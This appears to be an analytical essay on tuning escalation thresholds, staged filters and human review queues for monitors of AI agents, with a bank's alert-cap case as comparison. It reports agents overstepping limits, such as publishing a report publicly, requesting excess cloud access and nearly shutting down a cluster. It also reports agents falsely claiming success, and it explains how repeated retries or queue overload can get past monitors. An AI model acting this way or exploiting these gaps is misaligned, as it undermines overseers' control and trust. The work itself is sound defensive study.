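| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangers let through at that share | Dangers let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 64% | 56% | 69% |
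| 25 cases | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 cases | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, the reviewer catches more when the monitor escalates only some cases than when it escalates all of them. Turan says explicitly that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about how real reviewers behave.

The best escalation rates, 64 to 72%, shouldn't guide threshold settings. Rates that high would be expected in this test because two thirds of its actions were dangerous. Escalating 64% of the actions in the million-action example would produce 640,000 flags a day.

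The result also depends on the order in which people read the flags. In Turan's model, a case affects only the ones that come after it. If the reviewer started with the most suspicious flags, adding doubtful ones to the end of the queue could not affect the cases already read, and the reviewer would still catch at least 20% of the dangerous cases among the additions. Escalating everything would then be the best policy. Teams that review transcripts afterward can sort their queue this way and stop when they tire. The threshold matters more for teams that approve actions as they happen, because they have to review them roughly in the order they arrive.

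Sorting wouldn't solve every problem with a long queue. A reviewer who knows that most flags are false may demand more evidence for every flag, starting with the first, which this model leaves out. Someone could also overload reviewers on purpose to get a dangerous action approved, which is another reason to limit the number of flags each person receives.

### Should the company hire more reviewers instead?

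Setting the threshold to suit the number of reviewers can look like an excuse for having too few. On this view, the company should decide how much risk is acceptable, work out how many flags it must review to stay within that limit, and hire enough people to review them. In 2018, American authorities penalized U.S. Bank for capping its alerts to suit its staffing.

The price of attention supports this objection. If a catch saves $1 million and 11 reviewers stay alert, one more five-minute review is worth about $9,200 and costs $10. A company that refuses to pay for it either doesn't believe its own estimate of the loss or expects someone else to bear that loss. Raising capacity also helped more than tuning the threshold in Turan's simulation. Raising the reviewer's capacity from 10 cases to 50 reduced the share of dangers let through from 69% to 39% even when the monitor escalated everything,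 while choosing the best threshold for a capacity of 10 reduced it only to 56%.

A company can start thousands of new agents in a day, but hiring reviewers takes time. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), the number of outputs that need review, multiplied by the time each one takes, can't exceed the reviewers' available time. Hiring, training and better tools raise that limit, but more slowly than AI systems can increase their output. If the company ignores the limit, reviewers spend less time on each case and become more lenient. Many cases are then counted as reviewed even though they were approved in a hurry.

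Adding reviewers also won't help much if people miss dangers because nearly every flag is false. The company would then need a monitor that raises fewer false flags, or software that closes some of them before anyone reads them.

The company can also reduce the number of risky actions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for building legal controls into AI agents, would respond to too many escalations by narrowing what the agent may do or by requiring a second approver. Narrowing the agent's permissions is the better response, because a second approver adds work when people are already overloaded. It also gives the team that runs the agent a reason to fix whatever is causing the flags, whereas that team wouldn't notice if the company raised the threshold.

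In the short term, the company has to set a threshold that its current staff can handle, because flags only help if someone reads them properly. But it shouldn't treat that threshold as evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. If reviewing the next flag below the threshold would be worth thousands of dollars, the company should hire more reviewers or run fewer agents until that value falls.

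### Different thresholds for different actions

A company can set different thresholds for different agent actions. Since the cut-off depends on the loss, the same probability of danger can justify a review for one action and not for another. The table applies the cost rule to three kinds of mistake. The losses are invented, and reviewers are assumed to recognize 90% of dangers. The last column adds $1,000 to the cost of each review to represent a shortage of reviewer time.

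| Possible mistake | Loss avoided | Cut-off with plenty of reviewers | Cut-off when attention is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a draft file | $100 | 1 in 9 | never review |
| Deleting a shared branch | $5,000 | 1 in 450 | 1 in 4.5 |
| Publishing customer data | $1 million | 1 in 90,000 | 1 in 890 |

When time is short, every cut-off rises by the same factor, and the least serious kind of flag drops out of the queue altogether. With a single threshold, the team would have to ignore some possible leaks of customer data to review flags about deleted drafts.

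Turan's loss values also imply two thresholds, although the simulation used only one. Escalation is worthwhile above a probability of about 17% if missing an action that needed approval loses 5 units, and above 2% if missing an action that should have been blocked loses 50. In Yu and colleagues' river example, the losses from a miss and a false alarm differed so much that the cut-offs were 1% for a prediction of "safe" and 33% for "too warm".

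Reversibility affects both the threshold and the timing of the review. L is the loss that the review avoids, which may be much less than the damage the action does. A review the next morning avoids most of the loss if an engineer can restore a deleted branch from a copy, but it may prevent only a repeat if an agent has published customer data. Suppose preventing a repeat is worth $10,000, while preventing the publication would have been worth $1 million. The cut-off for the later review is then 1 in 900, a hundred times higher than for a check before publication. Irreversible actions are therefore best reviewed before they happen, even though the agent has to wait. Reversible actions can usually go ahead and join the queue for later review.

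A company that sets a separate threshold for each class of action needs separate evidence for each class. Jarmak recommends always requiring approval for a minimum set of actions, and giving agents more freedom one class at a time, without counting a good record in one class as evidence about another. An agent that has edited files safely for a year has shown little about how it handles payments. But if the company divides actions into too many classes, each will contain too few dangerous examples to estimate a probability. Most companies probably have enough data for only a few broad classes, such as easy to undo, hard to undo and impossible to undo.

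An agent can also do serious damage through many small actions, such as deleting 10,000 draft files one at a time, without any single action reaching the threshold for serious ones. The company needs to apply the rule to the running total as well as to each action, much as banks look for large deposits that customers have split into small ones.

The company can also reduce L. If losing a server's files would cost $50,000, the cut-off for reviewing a deletion is 1 in 4,500. If the company keeps hourly copies, so that a mistake costs only $500, the cut-off rises to 1 in 45 and the company can drop most of those flags from the queue. Unlike raising the threshold alone, this reduces both the reviewers' work and the possible harm.

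## Which flags can machines close before a person looks?

Hourly copies shorten the queue by making some mistakes easy to undo. A company can also have software reread the flags first, close the ones that look harmless, and pass the rest to a person. This second stage can be slower and more expensive than the monitor because it handles far fewer actions.

At the loose threshold in the million-action example, the monitor raised 90 true flags and about 10,000 false ones a day. Suppose a second stage keeps 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, and a third stage keeps the same percentages of what remains.

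| | True flags | False flags | Precision | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 105 |
| Strict threshold alone | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% | 11 |
| Loose threshold, then a second stage | 81 | 500 | 14% | 6 |
| Loose threshold, then two more stages | 73 | 25 | 74% | 1 |

With one extra stage, people read about half as much as they would at the strict threshold, and they receive 81 of the 100 real dangers instead of 70. The sensitivity d′ of the whole system rises from 3.6 to about 4.2, so the system is both stricter and better at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones. The higher precision should also help reviewers, since people miss more targets when targets are rare.

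Nobody sees the 9 true flags that the second stage closes. It closes about 9,500 false ones along with them, so a closed flag has about a 1 in 1,060 chance of being real, which is nine times the risk of an action picked at random. Under the cost rule for a $1 million loss, a flag is worth reading if its chance of being real is above 1 in 90,000 when the company has plenty of reviewers, or above 1 in 890 when their attention is scarce. A closed flag is well above the first cut-off and just below the second. Closing these flags by machine therefore makes sense when reviewers are busy, but recording them as harmless would be a mistake.

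### When two stages make the same mistakes

The table assumes that the stages err independently. Each stage then has a likelihood ratio, which is the share of dangerous actions it passes on divided by the share of harmless ones it passes on. The ratios multiply:

odds that a flag is real = odds that an action is dangerous × Λ₁ × Λ₂

In the example, the odds of danger are 1 to 9,999, the monitor's ratio Λ₁ is 90 and the second stage's ratio Λ₂ is 18. Multiplying these gives about one true flag for every six false ones.

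*Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools that test computer systems by attacking them, gives a similar example. The first stage catches 90% of real weaknesses and wrongly flags 30% of harmless findings, and the second stage has rates of 85% and 10%. If 5% of findings are real, the second stage raises precision from 14% to 57%. According to the survey, this gain disappears when both stages use the same family of models with different prompts, because such models tend to fail on the same inputs.

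Even a small overlap between the two stages' mistakes sends many more false flags to reviewers. Suppose some of the monitor's false flags confuse both stages for the same reason, so the second stage always keeps them. It keeps 5% of the other false flags, as before, and 90% of the true flags.

| Share of false flags that confuse both stages | False flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 14% |
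| 10% | 1,450 | 5.3% |
| 50% | 5,250 | 1.5% |
| All | 9,999 | 0.8% |

With an overlap of only 10%, precision is already lower than at the strict threshold.

The 10 dangerous actions that the monitor fails to flag never reach the second stage, so even a perfect second stage would not catch them. If the company also uses the second stage to search unflagged actions for the monitor's misses, it matters whether the two tend to miss the same dangers. A second stage that detected 90% of dangers independently of the monitor would find 9 of the 10. If it tended to miss what the monitor misses, it might find only one, and the company could wrongly conclude that the monitor misses almost nothing.

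People and machines can also miss the same dangers. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, each tester saw one clearly dangerous command, and Claude Code's automated check judged the same commands. Anthropic reports that the testers blocked 143 commands (13.6%) and the check blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed.

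The testers' errors overlapped with the check's, probably because some commands looked harmless. Of the 116 commands the check allowed, the testers blocked 6. They would have blocked about 16 if their errors had been unrelated to the check's. Adding the testers to the check would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers would have done much more harm if they had reviewed commands after the check and could release the ones it had blocked. Only 137 commands were caught by both the check and the testers, so detection would have fallen to 13%. People who know that a command has already been flagged would surely look harder than someone clicking through routine prompts. Still, the calculation shows why a company should measure how well its reviewers catch bad commands before giving them the final decision.

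### Asking the same model twice

The rule in *Agentic Security* implies that the classifier in Claude Code shouldn't gain much from its second pass, because the two passes get the same input apart from the final instruction. Both also used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, when Anthropic described the design.

Yet Anthropic's measured error rates imply that the second pass removed about 95% of the false flags and kept about 89% of the true ones. These rates are close to those assumed for the second stage in the million-action example. The rule therefore seems too strong, at least when the second pass includes reasoning and the first doesn't.

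Reasoning didn't help in the cases the classifier missed. In most of those that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of changes to shared code), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. In others, it treated approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one. Anthropic tried changing the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

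The second pass raised the miss rate less when consent was probably not in doubt. The rate rose from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data to outsiders, and from 6.6% to 17% on the 52 real cases.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on the real cases when it was given the agent's explanations and tool output. Without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangers but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Leaving out tool output, however, means that if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

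Giving the classifier more facts helped, although more explanation had not. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and showed Anthropic which ones its classifier missed. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Across the attacks Anthropic had seen and a separate unseen set, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The classifier now also receives information about whether there are unsaved changes before a command that could discard them.

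Machines are best at closing flags when the innocent explanation is a fact they can look up. In the branch deletion case, software can check whether the branches have already been merged into the main code or whether anyone has used them this month. It can't look up whether "old branches" meant those on the user's machine or those on the server. The user can answer that in a few seconds, whereas a reviewer on another team would have to guess. A flag that depends on what the user wanted should therefore go to the user if possible, and to the review team only if the user might be the problem.

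People also seem to give more thought to a few large decisions than to many small ones. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of its permission requests. Some of that gap must be because a plan gives them more to disagree with. But a user is also more likely to object to deleting branches on the server when the deletion is described in a plan than when the command appears as the fortieth permission prompt.

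### Using cheap rules to choose what a model reads

Claude Code's first pass is a language model, and running one on every action is expensive. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, tested a cheaper first stage made of fixed rules. Some rules match a single action, such as a shell command containing a certain pattern. Others match a sequence, such as an agent reading sensitive data and then sending something out. When a rule fires, a language model classifies the pending action as benign, suspicious or malicious based on the agent's recent history. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones flag the run.

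The researchers used the same model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to write the rules and to do the auditing. In each of five rounds, they showed it dangerous runs the system had missed and harmless runs it had flagged, and the model proposed changes to the rules and the auditing prompt. They then tested the resulting system on 149 recorded runs of office tasks, 81 of them unsafe.

| | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
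|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model audits every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Original rules choose | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Tuned rules choose | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned rules cut the number of audits by 71%. Detection fell by nearly nine percentage points, and the share of safe runs flagged fell by about six. These rates give a d′ of about 2.1 for auditing everything and 2.2 for the tuned version. The tuned system was therefore roughly as good at telling unsafe runs from safe ones, but had a higher threshold for flagging a run. With the original rules, d′ was only 0.8, so a poor first stage can badly weaken the system even when the second stage uses a capable model.

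The fall in false alarms, from 8 flagged runs to 4 out of 68 safe ones, is less certain than the saving. On 33 other safe runs that the researchers had kept for validation, the tuned version flagged 8, or 24.2%. Across both sets, it flagged 12 out of 101, about the same rate as auditing everything. The tuned version also had a rewritten prompt, so the rules may not be the only reason for its results.

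Full auditing caught ten unsafe runs that the tuned system missed. In five of them, the rules skipped the crucial action. Two of these actions were browser clicks identified in the records only by a number, so no rule could detect what the agent had clicked. Better records would help more here than a lower threshold. In the other five, the model checked the crucial actions but rated them too mildly or flagged too few of them as suspicious. The tuned system also caught three runs that full auditing missed.

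Zhang and colleagues chose rules by taking the detection rate and subtracting the false positive rate and a small penalty for cost. This gives a percentage point of detection the same weight as a percentage point of false positives, which is reasonable when half the runs are unsafe. At the base rate in the million-action example, it would mean accepting about 10,000 false flags for each extra unsafe action caught. A company tuning its own rules this way should first put its real base rate and losses into the formula.

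A simple program can sometimes do better than a language model at choosing what people should read. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for false successes, in which an agent reports that it has finished a task when it hasn't. It compared language models acting as judges with a small statistical classifier that uses the words in the transcript. When each method could send 10% of the runs to a person, the classifier found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the strongest judge.

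Picking runs at random would have found 10%, so the judge was almost useless for this purpose. Half of the small classifier's flags were real, which implies that about 7% of all runs were false successes and only about 9% of the judge's flags were real. The classifier took about a thousandth of a second per run, compared with four seconds for the judge. But such a classifier learns patterns from particular tasks and might do much worse on others. The paper concludes that neither method is precise enough to act without human review.

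Matching word patterns and having a model read the events are useful together in a staged system because they rely on different evidence and so are less likely to make the same mistakes. If a company mainly fears missing problems, it could send reviewers the runs that either method ranks highest, or if it mainly lacks reviewers, only the runs that both rank highly.

### How OpenAI arranges its layers

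OpenAI has added several automated stages to the monitoring of its own agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the March 2026 version. A monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking read each session after it ended, including the agent's commands and private reasoning, and sent suspicious cases to people. Across tens of millions of sessions, it raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or fewer than one per 10,000 sessions. It raised none at the highest level. So few alerts could mean that the agents behaved well or that the threshold was high.

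By October, four automated layers came before the human response, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The first layer is activation probes, small classifiers that read the numbers a model computes internally instead of the text it writes. The next three are, in order, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

Running the probe first and the investigating agent last makes economic sense. A probe adds little computation because it reads numbers the model already produces, so it can cover a huge amount of activity. An investigation takes much more computation, but few cases should get that far. The layers also use different evidence. A probe may respond to something that never appears in the text, and an investigating agent can presumably check facts that a reviewer of the transcript would have to take on trust. Their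 mistakes should therefore be less alike than those of two prompts to one model.

When a company's newest model monitors copies of itself, it may find the agent's reasoning persuasive for the same reasons the agent did. When OpenAI announced the March system, its staff said they also ran other monitors, including older models, over each transcript. An older model is probably a weaker judge, but it may make different mistakes.

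More layers also mean more chances to wrongly close a flag about a real danger. If each of four layers passed on 90% of the real dangers it received, only 66% would reach a person. For 90% to reach a person, each layer would have to pass on more than 97%, so a high detection rate at one layer is not very reassuring. OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. The most useful result from such tests is the share of cases that reach someone who can act.

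Testing a monitor on recorded incidents can make it look better than it is. A company can only record incidents that a person or system detected, and those that an earlier monitor caught are likely to be easy for the next monitor to catch. Simulated attacks avoid this problem but may differ from what agents do unprompted. Anthropic warns that Apollo's attacks were more malicious than anything it expects Claude to do on its own.

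Machines will probably close a growing share of flags. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI expects AI models to run most of its security operations, including defense against other models. OpenAI has no obvious alternative if agents do more work each month and the number of reviewers grows slowly. But as people read a smaller share of the flags, each machine's decisions to close flags matter more, and fewer people are able to notice when those decisions are wrong.

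### Software trained on past closures

A company with years of reviewed flags can build a second stage by training software to predict what its reviewers would decide. Banks have the most data for this, since their staff close millions of alerts a year. The software may also learn the reviewers' mistakes.

At the less fearful of the two banks in the earlier example, staff passed on 400 of 10,000 alerts and closed the rest, including 700 that involved real laundering. Software that learned to copy them perfectly would score 100% when tested against their past decisions, but it would close the same kinds of alerts. The bank might then reduce its staff, leaving nobody to discover the laundering that both the staff and the software had missed.

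The software could even make matters worse if investigators see only the 400 alerts it passes on, because their decisions on those alerts become the training data for the next version. Each version would then learn from a narrower set of cases. If the first version always closed alerts for one type of laundering, that type would never be labeled as laundering in the training data.

The danger is smaller where someone can confirm what happened, as with disputed card charges or deleted branches. AI companies could start by letting software close these flags. Where the only label is a reviewer's opinion, as with exaggerated test results, the software could rank the flags by urgency without closing any.

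Repeat flags are also good candidates for automatic closing. If a reviewer has checked a backup script and found it harmless, software can close further flags about it as long as the script, the agent's permissions and the destination of the data stay the same. This requires comparing the files, which machines do more reliably than people.

### Stopping the agent before anyone looks

Besides deciding whether a person should look at a flag, the second stage can stop the agent without waiting for one. Three cases that Claude Code's check caught inside Anthropic show why this can be necessary. In one, an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public website instead. In another, an agent asked for full administrative control of a cloud account when its task required only permission to read bills. In the third, an agent was about to shut down processes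 across some 2,000 parts of a computing cluster, along with training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Without the check, a person who read that transcript half an hour later would have been too late to prevent the shutdown.

OpenAI said in March that it sent its more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. That is fast for human review, but an agent that runs a command every ten seconds can run 180 commands in that time. Once someone opens the flag, they need more time to understand the case and perhaps find a colleague with the authority to shut the agent down.

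The decision to stop first depends on the harm that would happen during the wait. Let p be the chance that a flag is real, W the harm that a real danger would do before a person could act, and S the cost of stopping harmless work. Stopping first is better on average if

p × W > (1 − p) × S

or, put another way, if W is greater than S multiplied by the number of false flags for each true one. The table applies this to the average flag in three of the queues. The first cost, $200, is the earlier assumption about how much work a wrongful stop wastes. The second, $1, is a guess at the cost when the agent only has to try another approach.

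| | False flags per true flag | Stop first if waiting costs over (S = $200) | Stop first if waiting costs over (S = $1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold alone | 111 | $22,000 | $111 |
| Strict threshold alone | 14 | $2,900 | $14 |
| Loose threshold, then a second stage | 6 | $1,200 | $6 |

Making false blocks less disruptive helps more than improving the monitor, and Claude Code takes this approach. At its published error rates, its classifier would block 83 of the 100 dangerous actions in the million-action example and about 4,000 harmless ones, a precision of 2%. A team reviewing those flags would need more than 40 people. But the agent normally has to retry only once after a false block, so the company can tolerate thousands of false blocks.

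Allowing retries gives a persistent agent more chances to do the same dangerous thing in different ways. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the agent would succeed within three attempts 43% of the time. Real attempts are probably less independent, since the classifier would often block all of them for the same reason. Anthropic limits the number of blocks in order to catch such an agent. A retry suits honest mistakes, but where there's reason to suspect an attack or deliberate misconduct, the first block should end the task.

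Ending the task disrupts legitimate work when the monitor is wrong. The system that Zhang and colleagues built shuts down any agent it flags. At its false positive rate of 5.9%, it would shut down one harmless run in 17, which few companies would accept for everyday work. Security centers with many false alarms tend to turn off automatic responses, as Target had done before its 2013 breach. A milder response that staff leave on is safer than a drastic one they turn off. For example, the software could pause the agent, withdraw a single permission or cut off its network access until someone has reviewed the flag.

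Stopping an agent can be dangerous. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished, and halting one that is repairing a failed service may leave customers without that service. For such work, the company's engineers who run the system have to decide in advance what counts as a safe pause, such as finishing the current step and starting no new ones, because a monitor can't determine this from the transcript.

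A few kinds of action are serious enough that software should never be able to approve them. Claude Code has a category for such actions, which includes sending code or passwords to outsiders, and companies can add their own rules to it. The classifier can't allow these actions in any context. A user who wants one has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally, which is much harder to do out of habit than clicking a button on a prompt.

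The monitor can also fail to give an answer. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the auditing model's safety filters sometimes refused to process a transcript, mostly when it contained an attack. The researchers counted each refusal as a flag. Counting refusals as passes would have let through the cases that looked worst. Companies face the same choice when a monitor times out or a transcript is too long for it, and those that keep the software's default may be letting actions through without realizing it.

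When software wrongly stops an agent, the user complains within minutes, so the company soon has a fair estimate of how often it happens. Usually nobody notices a wrongly closed flag. Complaints will therefore push a company to loosen its automatic stops, but no comparable pressure will push it to tighten its automatic closures. The evidence on how Claude Code's automated check performs in real use has a similar gap, because it covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 2.4% of the flagged sessions with the automated check and 6.3% of those with manual approval. The comparison is encouraging, but users had chosen their own mode and another model graded the harm.

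Publishing accounts of individual cases could supply some of that pressure. In September 2026, OpenAI released six reports on unexpected or concerning behavior by its models over the previous six months, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Such reports are most useful to other companies when they give the times of the action, the flag, the human review and the stop. A company can shorten a long delay before the flag with a faster monitor, and one between the flag and the review with a shorter queue. If the delay comes after a person has understood the danger, neither will help, and the company needs to let its reviewers stop the agent themselves.

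## How can a team find out what it misses?

A review queue holds only what the monitor flagged, so reviewers can sort true flags from false ones but never see the dangerous actions that it missed. In the million-action example, a team at the strict threshold could work out its precision by the end of the day. It would have no record of the 30 dangerous actions the monitor let through, and its figures would be the same if there had been 300. Flags that a reviewer wrongly closes are almost as hard to find, because the log lists them as harmless.

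To find either kind of miss, someone has to check cases the system let through. U.S. Bank did this for about five years, and its response to the results became part of a criminal case.

### What U.S. Bank found below its threshold

U.S. Bank monitored transactions with a program called SearchSpace. One part scored how unusual each transaction was for the customer, and another applied 22 fixed rules. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank's parent company accepted as accurate, describes how the bank limited alerts from both. The bank set the scoring part to produce a fixed number of alerts a month, as the vendor had recommended, and cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009 even as the bank grew. It also capped alerts from the six rules that raised the most. For much of this time it had 25 to 30 investigators. In June 2013, more than 57,000 customers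 appeared in a report of suspicious wire transfers, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of those customers.

From at least 2007, staff also tested what the caps left out. In this below-threshold testing, they investigated cases that had scored just under the cut-off as if the software had raised an alert. By October 2009 they had tested 47 cases, and 17 had led to a suspicious activity report (SAR). An internal memo gave the rate as 26%, but 17 out of 47 is 36%. Two years later, the rates for the four rules tested ranged from 30 to 80%. Large American banks file about one report for every 25 alerts, or 4%. When cases just below a threshold lead to reports so much more often than ordinary alerts elsewhere, the threshold is almost certainly too high, and 47 reviews were enough to show this.

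The committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank didn't have the staff to investigate more alerts. In April 2012, the bank stopped the tests instead. The main reason was that the tests kept finding reportable activity. The employee who wrote the minutes left this out and gave a false reason, that most of these customers would eventually score high enough to raise an alert anyway. In the small sample behind this claim, fewer than half did. The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), could have asked to read the minutes.

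The OCC later made the bank reanalyze six-month periods of old transactions, which produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late SARs. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) attributes 1,528 of those SARs to the limits on alerts. About one new alert in 11 led to a SAR, a much lower rate than in the below-threshold tests. This is probably in part because those tests covered only the cases nearest the cut-off, and suspicious activity becomes rarer further below it. Even the lower rate may be inflated, since a bank under investigation has a strong incentive to report when in doubt.

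In February 2018, the parent company agreed to a $528 million penalty, including $75 million for the OCC, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. FinCEN assessed $185 million but required only $70 million on top of what the company was already paying. The total for all agencies was $613 million, according to MPR News' *U.S. Bank fined $613M for charges relating to money laundering protections* (2018). The penalties weren't only for the caps, because the criminal charges also covered the bank's failure to report a customer who ran an illegal lending scheme. FinCEN separately fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000.

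### Limiting the queue without hiding the cost

A team with a fixed staff has to limit its queue, and it can even catch more dangers that way than by flagging everything. American regulators still objected to U.S. Bank's caps, as well as to its secrecy. An OCC examiner had repeatedly warned the bank against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff, and FinCEN had told the industry that caps based on staff numbers were reckless. The bank had also chosen to have too few investigators. It had 32 in 2012, and later employed 228 people whose jobs included investigating alerts.

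A limit based on capacity becomes concealment when the people who could pay for more reviewers, or who supervise the company, don't learn what the limit causes the team to miss. In December 2009, the officer who ran U.S. Bank's program cited the below-threshold results in a request to discuss staffing and got no reply. In 2013, a senior official removed every mention of the caps from a presentation for the chief executive.

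A threshold can also work as a cap without looking like one. After a new officer ordered an end to the fixed monthly number, staff replaced it with a score threshold chosen to give about the same result, and the monthly total stayed between 380 and 610. Anyone who saw only the new setting would have taken it for a judgment about risk. An AI company should therefore record why it chose a threshold, what its latest tests found below it, and who accepted that result.

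The case also suggests why companies may prefer not to test. The 2009 memo warned that a regulator could use the results to argue that the bank should investigate more alerts. If a company can get into trouble for what its tests find but not for failing to run them, it has a reason to stop testing. A regulator or board could remove that reason by requiring the tests and judging managers on how they respond to the results.

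Someone other than the monitor's own team should check the results. The employee who managed SearchSpace wrote the reviews of whether it worked, and a colleague signed them on the understanding that signing did not validate anything. Anthropic, by contrast, had an outsider from METR spend three weeks looking for weaknesses in its monitoring. According to Anthropic's 2026 risk report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, the search found several that the company hadn't known about.

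### How many random reviews does it take?

The simplest way to estimate misses is to review a random sample of the actions that the monitor didn't flag. If a share p of them is dangerous, the chance that n random reviews include no dangerous action is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a team reviews n actions and finds no problems, it can say with 95% confidence that the rate of problems is below about 3/n, because at that rate the chance of finding none is about 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

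At the strict threshold, the monitor misses 30 dangerous actions among about 999,000 unflagged ones, or 1 in 33,000. A team that reviewed 1,000 unflagged actions a day would come across a dangerous one about every 33 days. At five minutes each, those reviews would occupy about ten people, nearly as many as it takes to review the whole strict queue.

In the meantime, finding no misses is weak evidence that the monitor catches most dangerous actions. One day without finding a miss shows only that the monitor probably misses fewer than 3,000 dangerous actions a day, which is uninformative because there are only 100 in total. The limit falls to about 90 a day after 33 days without finding a miss, and to 30 after 100 days. Even if the monitor missed 30 dangerous actions every day, the team would find nothing in 37% of 33-day periods.

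These figures assume that reviewers recognize every danger they see. If they recognize 80%, the limit becomes 3/(0.8n), and they find one danger about every 42 days.

Reviewing the same number of actions should take less time if the team samples whole sessions instead of single actions, because a reviewer who reads a session from start to finish has to work out what the user wanted only once. This doesn't solve the problem by itself, since the chance of finding a missed danger in five sessions of 200 actions each is about the same as in 1,000 actions sampled individually.

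### Where to look first

A team can find misses much faster by looking where they are likely to be. The table compares four places to look in the million-action example. The first row assumes the reviewer from the earlier example, who correctly suspects 80% of the true flags and closes the rest.

| Cases reviewed | Share that are dangerous | Dangers per 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that a reviewer closed | 1 in 65 | 15 |
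| Actions between the loose and strict thresholds | 1 in 450 | 2.2 |
| All unflagged actions | 1 in 33,000 | 0.03 |
| Actions below the loose threshold | 1 in 99,000 | 0.01 |

Reviewing actions just below the strict threshold finds about 70 times as many dangerous actions as reviewing unflagged actions at random. Within ten days, the team would find about 22 and could estimate fairly well that 20 dangerous actions a day fall just below the threshold.

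The monitor also misses 10 dangerous actions a day that score below the loose threshold, and this method would never find them. These are the actions the monitor rates least suspicious, like the tampered clock that METR's monitor gave a suspicion score of 0. If nearly all scores are 0 or 10, the band contains hardly any actions to sample.

It makes sense to draw most reviews from just below the threshold and some from everything else, but the second group gives only a very rough estimate of what the team misses. Suppose the team reviews 100 actions a day from below the loose threshold. It would find a dangerous one about once in three years, and on that day its estimate of the dangerous actions missed there would jump from zero to nearly 10,000.

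A team is more likely to find dangers that the monitor scores as harmless if it searches using evidence other than those scores. Anthropic's staff spent tens of hours reading transcripts from Mythos Preview's training and testing. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts at random, by text search, or by other methods that ignored the models' scores. They report not finding many important misses, though tens of hours of reading can rule out only common failures, not rare ones.

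### Activity that never reaches the monitor

No row in the table includes actions that the monitor never scores. U.S. Bank let non-customers send money through Western Union at its branches, but SearchSpace didn't cover those transfers, so no test of its thresholds could have found the problem. When the bank examined six months of the transfers, it filed 431 late SARs.

AI companies have similar gaps. One monitor for Mythos Preview covered a quarter of the action steps of the most common internal agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) says the company's after-the-fact monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. A team should therefore draw its random sample from a full record of what agents did, such as server logs, rather than from the monitor's records.

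A search can also fail because it starts from an incomplete list. In July 2026, Anthropic began searching its test transcripts for incidents in which Claude had internet access and affected outsiders. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter that the search began two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and that one incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. The first search left out a group of transcripts from tests in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

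Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that matched. The scan found all four known incidents again. This is a useful but weak check on the method, because a scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the people who designed the scan knew what the four looked like.

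### Planting cases with a known answer

A team can plant test cases instead of waiting for rare real dangers. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. The software records whether the screener reports the weapon and then reveals that it was a test. This lets managers measure detection steadily, which they couldn't do with real weapons alone because those are too rare.

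Planted cases are better for measuring detection than for improving it, since the gains in the laboratory studies were modest. They may also bias the measurement slightly by making targets more common. Adding 20 planted cases to the strict queue would raise the share of real or planted dangers from 6.5% to 8.3%. If a team plants cases only one week in four, its reviewers may therefore do better that week than in the other three.

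A team can test the whole system by inserting a test transcript before the monitor. Putting a case straight into the review queue tests only the reviewer.

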